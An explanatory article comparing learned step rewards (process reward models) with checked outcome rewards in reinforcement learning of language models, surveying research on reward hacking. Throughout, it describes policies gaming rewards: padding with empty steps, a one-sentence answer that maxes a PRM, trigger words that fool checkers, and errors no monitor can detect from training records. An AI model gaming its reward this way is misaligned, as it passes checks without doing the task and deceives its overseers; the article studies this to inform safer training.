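# Whether learned step rewards are easier to game than checked outcome rewards

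## What are learned step rewards and checked outcome rewards, and what is in dispute?

Developers train a large language model to predict text, and many then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a procedure scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the score is its *reward*. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of training, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, to produce the "reasoning models" they released in 2024 and 2025.

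For reasoning tasks, the reward usually comes from either a *process reward model* (PRM) or a *checker*. A PRM is a second neural network that has learned to score each step of a written solution. A checker is an ordinary program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs code against unit tests (small automatic tests of whether the code behaves as it should). A reward that the policy gets only when a checker accepts the result is a *checked outcome reward*, and training on it is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). An *outcome reward model* (ORM) is a hybrid, a learned network that gives a single score to the whole solution. Researchers disagree about which of these rewards a policy can more easily increase without getting better at the task.

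### One problem, three kinds of score

Suppose a policy is asked what fraction of a 64-litre tank is full, in lowest terms, when the tank contains 16 litres. The policy writes this:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 in 16 against the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4.
3. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but step 2 is invalid, since the same trick would turn 12/24, which is 1/2, into 1/4. A checker extracts "1/4", compares it with the stored answer and returns 1, ignoring the first two steps. A good PRM returns one number per step, something like 0.98, 0.05 and 0.40. A poor one that barely distinguishes cancelling digits from cancelling factors might return 0.98, 0.90 and 0.94. An ORM returns one number for the whole solution, perhaps 0.85, which estimates the probability that the solution is right from the text alone, with no stored answer to compare.

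In the usual design, as Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, set it out, the score of step t is

rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ))

where x is the problem, s₁ to sₜ are the steps so far, f is the network, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training moves rₜ towards a label for that step, usually 1 for good and 0 for bad. So everything depends on the labels, and there are two main ways to get them.

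In the PRM800K dataset, people labelled each step of the solutions. This gives careful labels but is expensive, because each step needs its own verdict, and Zheng and colleagues count an average of 7.1 and 13.4 steps per solution in two standard test sets for PRMs.

The cheaper way to label steps is to sample continuations. A language model finishes the solution many times from the end of step 2, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes that step's label. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this takes about ten times as many samples for each step as for whole answers alone. The label measures the chance of reaching the right answer rather than the step's validity, which a human labeller judges. Every sensible continuation from "which leaves 1/4" ends in the right answer, so the nonsense step gets a label close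 to 1. A PRM trained on these labels learns which steps tend to precede right answers, and it learns validity only to the extent that valid steps do so.

A process reward model (PRM) can be trained without step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that if the score from an outcome reward model (ORM) takes the form of a ratio between two language models' probabilities for the same text, the score splits into parts, so training on whole-answer labels also yields step scores. Adding step labels to that model brought no further gain.

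### How a reward changes the policy

DeepSeek's algorithm was *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which many later experiments also use. It samples a group of answers to one question, scores each, and compares each answer with the rest of its group. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

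The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing the probability of any one answer, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a run on a 32-billion-parameter model that used groups of 16 answers.

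Suppose the policy answers the tank problem four times, once soundly, once by cancelling digits, and twice wrongly. The checker returns 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training reinforces the digit-cancelling answer as strongly as the sound one. *PAMT* (2026), which describes a training method for machine translation that adds step rewards, explains that plain GRPO puts the reward on the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and gives every token in the answer the same advantage. The invalid cancellation in step 2 is therefore reinforced as much as the correct set-up in step 1. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it is the main reason for using step scores.

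If all four answers had been right, each reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. Such a *silent group* teaches the policy nothing. A PRM almost never produces one, because its scores are fractions that differ a little from answer to answer. The policy therefore learns something from nearly every group, but the lesson can be wrong. Suppose a group has two answers, the sound one with an average step score of 0.92 and the digit-canceller with 0.94. The mean is 0.93, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are −1 and +1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a scoring error of 0.02 into a full-strength push toward the unsound answer, whereas a checker would have given no push.

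### What counts as gaming

The *gold reward* measures what the designer actually wants. The designer can seldom compute it during training, so the algorithm increases a stand-in, the *proxy reward*. *Reward hacking* happens when the proxy reward rises while the gold reward stalls or falls. A plot in DeepSeek's supplement shows an example over about 700 training steps, in which the score from a learned helpfulness model rises while the policy's pass rate on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls.

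A reward's *exploitable surface* (sometimes called the Goodhart surface) is the set of behaviours that a policy can reach and that raise the proxy without raising the gold. GRPO strengthens only what the policy has already written, so a flaw does no harm until the policy samples an answer that hits it. Researchers often count a reward's errors on a fixed set of solutions, but that count is a poor measure of the exploitable surface unless the solutions resemble what the policy will write under training.

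A *false positive* is a wrong step or result that the reward accepts. *Selection error* is the chance that the reward scores the worse of two outputs higher, or the probability that R(a) > R(b) when G(a) < G(b), where R is the proxy reward and G is the gold reward. The poor PRM made a selection error on the tank problem. The checker gave both answers 1, so it made no selection error, but it didn't score the better answer higher either.

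All of these depend on what the gold reward is, so the designer has to choose it first. On the tank problem, the checker made no mistake if the goal is a right answer, but if the goal is sound reasoning, it returned a false positive, and training on it will produce more of them. Cui and colleagues refer to both goals in the same paper. They adopt "exact match with ground truth" for their maths reward, in line with recent research that treats such rewards as "unhackable", but a few pages earlier they warn that rewarding only the end of an answer may encourage "spurious solutions" with wrong steps and right answers. The two statements can both be true because the first takes the answer as the goal and the second takes the reasoning.

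*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers in mathematics and engineering, explicitly adopts the second goal. (It shares only its acronym with the PRIME method of Cui and colleagues, which adds learned token-level scores to a checked outcome.) In the benchmark's training experiments, the reward depends on both whether the final answer matches and whether a verifier judges the derivation consistent with it, so a lucky guess is penalized and the digit-canceller counts as having cheated.

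### Who holds what

DeepSeek's position is the most quoted. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for a correct final answer and for following a format, and placed no constraint on the reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In the January 2025 preprint, the team explained that it did not use a neural reward model for R1-Zero, either outcome or process, because it found that such a model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training.

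The supplement also lists PRMs under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and gives three reasons, only the last of which is about gaming. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned PRM, once in use, "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes computing power and complicates the pipeline.

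"Inevitably" is a strong word for the evidence DeepSeek presents. The team cites a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues, who studied learned reward models that score whole responses. The supplement's own plot of hacking concerns the helpfulness model, which also scores whole responses, and none of its figures shows a PRM run. The team also says that its failures do not imply that these approaches cannot work, and that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers. The fairest reading is probably that DeepSeek is reporting a practical judgement about learned rewards in general, after trying both kinds at a scale few others have.

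Cui and colleagues share much of this view. They agree that a fixed reward model eventually leads to over-optimisation, and that step labels are too expensive to refresh during training, which leaves PRMs "particularly vulnerable to reward hacking". They add that a wrong step can still help by ruling out a branch of the search, so it's unclear what score it deserves. DeepSeek dropped the step scores, but Cui and colleagues kept them and looked for a cheaper way to update the scorer as the policy changes. The reward they call "unhackable" is exact match in mathematics. For code, they used the share of test cases passed, which is only as good as the tests.

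Zheng and colleagues rank ORMs as the most resistant to hacking. They consider PRMs more susceptible, especially to padding with long, empty steps, and rule-based rewards the most susceptible when the rules are badly specified. The argument for this ranking has two flaws, which weaken its apparent support for outcome rewards.

The survey credits outcome reward models (ORMs) with "ground-truth verification", which is what a checker does. A learned ORM has no ground truth when it scores an answer. It had correct labels in training, and so, in a weaker way, did the process reward model (PRM). The survey therefore ranks a mixture of the learned ORM and the checker first. It ranks rule-based rewards last, although most other writing includes the checker in that class.

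Zheng and colleagues infer that the step signals of process reward models (PRMs) are noisier and easier to hack from the spread of text lengths in PRM800K, where the standard deviation is 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole trajectories. These figures don't support that inference, because they measure length without connecting it to reward, and no policy was trained. The comparison of lengths is also odd. A whole solution is the sum of its steps, so its length should normally vary more than the length of a single step, by about three times if it has ten independent steps. The smaller figure for trajectories suggests an average over steps, which would vary less than single steps do. The conclusion about padding may well be right, but testing it would require padding some steps to see whether their scores rise, or training a policy on the scores and tracking the gold reward.

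*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the opposite ranking, in a table that lists ORMs as "easier to hack" and PRMs as "harder to hack". The ORM in that table is itself a learned model, trained on prompts and answers with correctness labels, so the two rankings are partly about different things. The guide also cites potential-based reward shaping, a theorem about which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem covers extra rewards that equal the change in some "potential" from one state to the next, so that they cancel out along the way. A plain sum of PRM scores doesn't have that form, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to PRMs.

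Some researchers challenge the word "unhackable" more directly, arguing that outcome rewards are themselves highly hackable. They coined the term "Miracle Steps" for sudden jumps to a right answer with no valid derivation behind them. A model that makes such a jump still earns the reward, but without the sound reasoning the reward is meant to encourage.

The dispute remains open, and researchers are still working on learned step rewards. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (October 2026) describes a method that turns an existing PRM's scores into a reward for every token. The paper reports that this method achieved higher accuracy than the outcome reward across several model families, and reached the outcome reward's best accuracy in a quarter to a third of the training steps. It also reports that the gain depends on the quality of the PRM and may shrink where the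 PRM is unreliable. Results like this make it hard to argue that step scores always ruin training, but they don't show that step scores are hard to game. A reward that can be exploited in many ways can still help as long as training stops early or the PRM is accurate on the kinds of outputs the policy produces.

### Three differences in one comparison

"PRM against checker" sounds like a comparison of one thing with another. The rewards in use differ in more ways than that.

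| Reward | Scores per solution | What computes the score | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | one per step | learned model | steps |
| ORM | one | learned model | whole solution |
| Answer matching or unit tests | one | program | result |
| Language model comparing the answer with a reference | one | learned model | result |
| Formal proof tool applied line by line | one per line | program | steps |

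The lower two rows both have real examples. DeepSeek's supplement lists rule-based rewards and a language model given a reference answer as two robust defences against reward hacking, although the language model is learned and the team distrusts learned rewards elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues describe FOVER, a system that uses formal verification tools to label individual steps, so a program can judge steps where the reasoning is formal enough.

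A PRM differs from a checker in three ways. It gives many scores instead of one, it is a learned model instead of a program, and it judges steps instead of the result. If a policy games the PRM but not the checker, any of these differences could be the cause, and a training experiment that compares only those two rewards cannot show which.

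## Why would scoring every step give a model more to exploit?

We might expect scoring every step to give a model more to exploit for three reasons. A PRM that gives many scores has many chances to give a wrong one. The designer has to combine those scores into one signal, and most ways of combining them create a loophole. A PRM also keeps changing the policy on problems where a checker would give every answer the same reward. Each reason depends on assumptions about the PRM's errors, and some of them look weaker given the numbers.

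### More chances for error

Suppose a PRM overrates a worthless step 5% of the time, and a policy writes ten worthless steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one overrated step is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A model with the same error rate that scored the whole solution once would overrate it 5% of the time.

The 40% figure applies only if all ten steps are bad, because only a bad step can be a false positive. A ten-step solution with two bad steps has a 10% chance of containing an overrated step. A single overrated step also does little harm if the reward averages it with nine others.

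Averaging can make step scores safer than a single score. Suppose two solutions differ by 0.05 in true average quality, and every score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each solution gets one score, the worse solution scores higher 36% of the time. If each gets ten step scores and the reward is their average, that falls to 13%, because the errors largely cancel.

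Errors that the step scores share don't cancel. Suppose the PRM also scores confident phrasing 0.1 too high, and the worse solution uses it in every step. That solution now wins 64% of the time with one score and 87% of the time with ten, because extra scores make the result more consistent even when it is wrong.

The average of n scores whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten scores reduces error less than averaging two independent ones. Real correlations may well be that high. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors in RLVR, cites an estimate that nine leading language models acting as judges are equivalent to about two independent judges. That estimate is for different judges rather than different steps, but one network's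 errors on ten consecutive steps by the same writer are unlikely to be much more independent.

### How the scores combine

Standard GRPO needs one number per answer, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the step scores. The table applies four rules to three answers: five good steps, the same five steps followed by twenty empty ones, and a single safe remark such as "We need the fraction of the tank that is full".

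| Rule | Five good steps (0.9 each) | The same plus twenty empty steps (0.2 each) | One safe remark (0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 8.5 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.59 | almost 0 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

If step scores are summed, the twenty empty steps add 4.0, four times the checked success reward of 1. A wrong answer with five mediocre steps at 0.5 and the same padding totals 6.5, while a right answer with five good steps totals 5.5, including the success reward. The PRM correctly gave the empty steps a low score, but because scores are never negative, extra steps can raise the total and never lower it. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would make empty steps lower the total, but a true and useless step at 0.98 would still raise it.

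Averaging the step scores stops a policy from raising its reward just by adding steps, but it lets high-scoring filler offset a bad step. A solution with four steps at 0.9 and one bad step at 0.05 averages 0.73. If the policy adds twenty restatements of the problem at 0.98 each, the average rises to 0.93.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), which proposes a way of mixing the two kinds of reward, describes the product and the minimum as the usual choices when a PRM's scores replace the checker's verdict. Neither rule rewards padding, but both score the safe remark above the real solution. The product also penalises length itself, since ten sound steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60, while two weaker steps at 0.9 multiply to 0.81. So a policy can raise its reward by saying almost nothing. The training runs with minimum scoring in the next section bear on whether policies do this.

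If the goal is sound reasoning, scoring every step can also leave a model less to exploit, provided the answer's score is its lowest step score. An answer with m flaws then scores high only if the PRM misses all of them. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent errors, the chance of that is 0.05ᵐ, or 5% for one flaw, 0.25% for two and about 0.01% for three. A checker that reads only the final answer lets any number of flaws through as long as that answer matches.

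Again, how far the chance of passing shrinks depends on how independent the PRM's errors are. If one style of writing makes the PRM overrate everything, the chance stays near 5% however many flaws an answer has. The policy can also produce answers with only one well-disguised flaw. And because training involves many samples, some answers with several flaws will pass even if the errors are independent. Among 100,000 answers with two flaws each, about 250 would pass, and gaming the PRM then depends on whether the policy can reproduce whatever let them through.

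Taking the minimum step score can also penalize sound solutions. If the PRM underrates a sound step 5% of the time, a sound ten-step solution has about a 40% chance of a wrongly low score. Agrawal and colleagues similarly object that under any rule that combines step scores into one number, one biased step can distort the reward for the whole response.

### More optimisation pressure

If each answer passes the checker with probability p and the group has G answers, the probability of a silent group, from which GRPO learns nothing, is

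pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With a group of eight, this probability is 0.85 for a hard problem with p = 0.02 and below 0.01 for one with p = 0.5. The outcome reward therefore often gives no signal on hard problems. The same happens on very easy ones, but there it hardly matters because the policy already solves them.

Agrawal and colleagues measured how often all of a model's sampled answers to a problem failed. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this happened on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, and on 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH set. One pass of GRPO training lowered these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%. The policy can still change on these problems because the penalty for drifting from the reference model stays active, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that this can cause unlearning.

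Out of 1,000 problems with p = 0.02, a model would learn something from the checker on about 150. It would learn something from a PRM on nearly all of them, because a PRM almost never produces a silent group. Learning from the other 850 could help a lot and is the main attraction of step scores, but the PRM is probably least reliable on those problems. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the product of a PRM's scores with the correctness of the answers, the two agreed reasonably well on problems from MATH but much less well on harder sets, where many correct solutions got low scores.

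The lack of signal from a checker on hard problems protects the policy only if the checker rarely accepts wrong answers. Even a low false-positive rate can be large relative to the policy's success rate. Suppose the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers. On a problem with p = 0.02, it then accepts 6.9% of all answers, and 71% of those are wrong. The chance that a group has no accepted answers drops from 0.85 to 0.56, and most of the new updates reinforce wrong answers.

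### What an error rate can predict

The theory of noisy rewards starts from one reward per answer. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi show that, if errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the average reward is

ρ⁺ + J·r*, with J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group average, so the constant ρ⁺ drops out and the errors merely scale the learning signal by J. With 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.85. This is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the mean; dividing by the standard deviation brings in another factor.

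In a mathematical analysis described in the survey, Rad and colleagues found that learning speed is proportional to J when J is positive, and that learning drifts when J is zero and collapses when J is negative. Some experiments fit this surprisingly well. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, scored 72.02% on 500 MATH problems after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.85% after training with clean rewards.

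Other results fit less well. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although J was 0.4. False positives also lowered scores more than false negatives at equal J. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments at J = 0.3, the score was 14.6 when false positives dominated, 16.0 when false negatives did, and 20.8 with clean rewards.

None of this theory covers step scores, and extending it to a sum of them changes the conclusion. If an answer has T steps and the PRM errs on each at the same rates, the average total reward is T·ρ⁺ + J times the number of good steps. The term T·ρ⁺ differs between short and long answers, so subtracting the group average no longer removes it. At a 5% false-positive rate, twenty worthless steps earn 1.0 on average, the same as a checked success. A policy cannot exploit purely random errors when it gets one reward per answer, but when step scores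 are summed, those errors reward it for writing more steps. Dividing the total by T removes this incentive but brings back the dilution problem.

### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

The formula for J assumes *random* errors, which don't depend on what the answer looks like once its correctness is fixed. A *systematic* error depends on some property of the problem or the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A trained PRM and an answer-matching program are both fixed functions of the text, so either will normally repeat its mistake on the same input. The random model is therefore an idealisation for both.

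Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately broke a checker in different ways and used it to train models. The task was arithmetic with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the true answer is always available. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps per run, using a close relative of GRPO. Before training, the models got about 20% and 16% of answers right, respectively.

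| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B, % right after training | OLMo3-7B, % right after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
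| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's accuracy by about three points. Accepting every answer that contained the word "python" made its accuracy collapse. The policy learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, rather than just adding the word to good solutions. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of reasoning that was mostly correct, so accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

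To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average true advantage (computed with a perfect checker) of the answers that contain the trigger. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained a separate model for each of several dozen three-word triggers. The outcome depended mainly on the conditional advantage and on how often the trigger appeared before training. Frequent triggers with a negative advantage led to collapse, rare ones with a negative advantage mostly died out, and triggers with a positive advantage tended to produce a plateau.

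Gupta and Joshi summarise this as harm that follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. The original paper doesn't state a product, and its own examples don't fit one:

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.011 | 0.72 |
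| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

As the product falls, the final reward rises from 0.68 to 0.89 and then drops to 0.02. The two negative triggers have almost the same advantage but opposite outcomes, so there seems to be a frequency above which the policy finds the trigger before it learns the task. It's hard to conclude more from four examples.

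A checker's overall error rate was consistently a poor guide to how training turned out. A checker that accepted near-misses on only one side of the true answer began with fewer false positives than one that accepted them on both sides, yet training came out worse. The result also depended on how readily the policy produced the wrong answers that the checker accepted. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" trained normally with the checker that made the other models collapse. A checker that accepted any answer within a certain length range usually caused only a delay, because the policy had trouble hitting the range.

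Using a perfect checker on every tenth training step turned most plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse, one of the worst faults, required the checker on every second step, and even then the trigger generally remained alongside correct reasoning.

All of these errors were artificial, on one narrow task, and each answer got a single reward of 0 or 1. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) instead studies the false positives of real test suites, and notes that work on robustness has so far dealt mostly with random errors. Extending Egashira and colleagues' findings on triggers to PRMs is therefore an inference, but a fairly natural one. If a phrase that a PRM overrates appears in 1% of steps, it appears at least once in about 18% of twenty-step answers. A PRM also attaches the reward to the exact step containing the phrase, and this better credit assignment helps the policy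 learn tricks faster, as well as the task.

Once a policy has found an exploitable error, training can make it spread. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a fixed checker that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If acceptance goes from 50% to 60% while q goes from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward has risen and the rate of right answers has fallen from 40% to 36%. They show that q grows exactly when

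(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions of change in the policy's parameters that make right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The product on the left is positive when changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right ones. The term with q is never negative and grows with q, so an increase in accepted errors can lead to further increases.

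Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the record would contain the same prompts, answers and rewards whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. These results assume exact, noise-free training with one binary reward per answer. They give reason for caution about checkers, but they don't show whether step scores make the growth condition easier to meet.

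### How far a policy can push a learned reward

The classic measurements of reward hacking come from learned rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every point, so they replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the large model's score as the gold reward.

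They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the original policy (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ). For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve rises, peaks and falls. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone by d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. The other method they tried, sampling n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, gave R(d) = d(α − βd). They fitted that formula to values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

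Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which made the peak later and higher. More training data also helped, though not along a clean curve, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiments produced no explicit law for data size. A larger policy did not overoptimise more, which is reassuring if it holds for much stronger models. The researchers who ran the experiments warned that it might not, since their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately.

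Their analysis also covers a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Only a fraction Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) of any gain in such a proxy is a gain in the gold reward. With equal variances, that fraction is half. If ten step scores carry independent noise of that size and the reward averages them, the fraction rises to 91%. This noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of the curve mainly to distribution shift, in which the policy starts to write answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping, and averaging over steps would not correct this.

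Every proxy in these experiments was a learned model that gave one score to a whole response, and the gold reward was also a learned model. The results are therefore good evidence against trusting a fixed learned reward for long, but the experiments didn't compare such rewards with step scores or a checker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

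In this group, only *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) includes rewards at every step in its mathematics. It studies small artificial environments, such as grids, with a finite number of states and actions. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The total reward is a linear function of that point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces.

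This gives a simple picture of reward hacking. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the gold reward's, the gold reward rises at first. Then the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which may lower the gold reward. The gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments with different environments and rewards. The drop was larger when the angle between the two rewards was larger.

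Karwowski and colleagues also show that stopping early can avoid the drop with certainty, given a reliable upper limit on the angle. On average, though, the policy lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable gold reward, depending on the environment. There is also no obvious way to get such a limit for a PRM.

In this setting an outcome reward is a reward that is zero everywhere except at the end. The risk of gaming depends on a reward's angle to the gold reward, and a dense reward can have a small angle or even none, as potential-based shaping shows. So the geometry doesn't support the idea that scoring more steps is worse in itself. In the paper's one direct test of sparsity, rewards with more zeros had a slightly smaller drop, but sparsity explained only about 1% of the variation. The test put zeros into both the gold reward and the proxy, so it didn't compare a sparse and a dense proxy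 for the same goal. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because the paper defines its sparsity setting as the share of values set to zero but uses a default of 1, which would leave no reward at all.

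## What happens when a model is trained on step scores alone?

At least four research groups have published detailed runs in which a PRM supplied the whole reward. In nearly all of them the policy ended up raising its step scores without solving more problems. Some ways of using the scores delayed this long enough for the policy to improve a good deal first. Three of the groups also trained a policy on checked outcomes for comparison. Without that second run, the policy, the problems or the training algorithm could be to blame for a failure instead of the reward. (PRM-only runs also serve as comparison arms for VeriGate and PAPO, two methods that mix step scores with a checker's verdict.)

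### A small policy on hard problems

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems using GRPO, with a PRM's score as the only reward. It did this with two public PRMs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the reward was the last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest step score.

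With the Skywork PRM, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of right answers peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. By then the policy was answering with a single sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This is the safe remark that outscores a real solution under the minimum rule, and an ordinary training algorithm found it without anyone looking for it. In a separate test on fixed solutions, deleting the question lowered the Qwen PRM's reward by only 0.07 on average, which may explain why one sentence was enough for every problem.

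The Skywork run ended differently, in long and elaborate answers that were wrong. To see what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its answers to problems from AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, while keeping the mathematics the same. The untrained policy averaged a reward of 0.246, the trained one 0.641, and the reworded answers of the trained one 0.472. So rewording removed

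(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

of the gain, and they attribute that share to style. The figure holds for one PRM and one test, although the paper's abstract attaches it to PRMs in general. It also doesn't mean that the other 57% was better reasoning. Some of that may be sounder partial work that still ended in a wrong answer, but accuracy on the training problems had barely moved, so much of it was probably content that the PRM overrates however it is worded.

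Rewording had little effect before training. On a fixed set of solutions, it lowered the scores from a larger Skywork PRM by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.17 for the trained policy's answers. The comparison is rough because the PRMs differ in size, but it fits the idea that a reward's errors on a fixed set understate what a policy can exploit. Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to search for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked well on the smallest PRM, barely on the larger Skywork PRM, and not at all on the Qwen PRM, yet the policy trained on the Qwen PRM still collapsed within 100 steps.

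I would not put much weight on these runs as a comparison of rewards, because there was no checked-outcome run.

Tiwari and colleagues' policy started at 3–4% on AIME 2024, which is about one of its 30 problems. With a checker, most groups of attempts would have contained no correct answer and so given the policy nothing to learn from. The policy would probably have stayed close to where it started, avoiding the collapse but learning little. The set-up also favours gaming, since a policy that can't earn reward by solving problems can earn it only by exploiting the PRM.

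### Summing the scores or taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test in *Stop Summation*. They trained one PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it with three Qwen base models and about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. They trained each base model separately on PRM scores only, on checked outcomes only, and on a mix of the two in which the checker had answers for one problem in ten. All runs used the same data and code, but the PRM-only runs used half the learning rate.

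Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. When Cheng and colleagues did this, training collapsed at step 25, whether they used the PRM alone or the mix. By step 80 the policy averaged around 30% on five benchmarks, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

Their PRM gives negative scores to wrong steps, so padding an answer with bad steps wouldn't have raised the reward. But planning steps earned high scores and calculations risked negative ones, so the policy learned to plan without calculating. Asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, one such policy wrote seven steps naming the identities to apply and never put in a number.

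The remedy, a method called PURE, changes how much credit each step gets. If step w has the lowest score of the n steps, the return of step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get no credit. A wrong calculation therefore counts against the plan that led to it, much as a zero from a checker counts against a whole answer. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over the five benchmarks.

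| Base model | Untrained | PRM only (minimum) | Checked only | PRM plus checker on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

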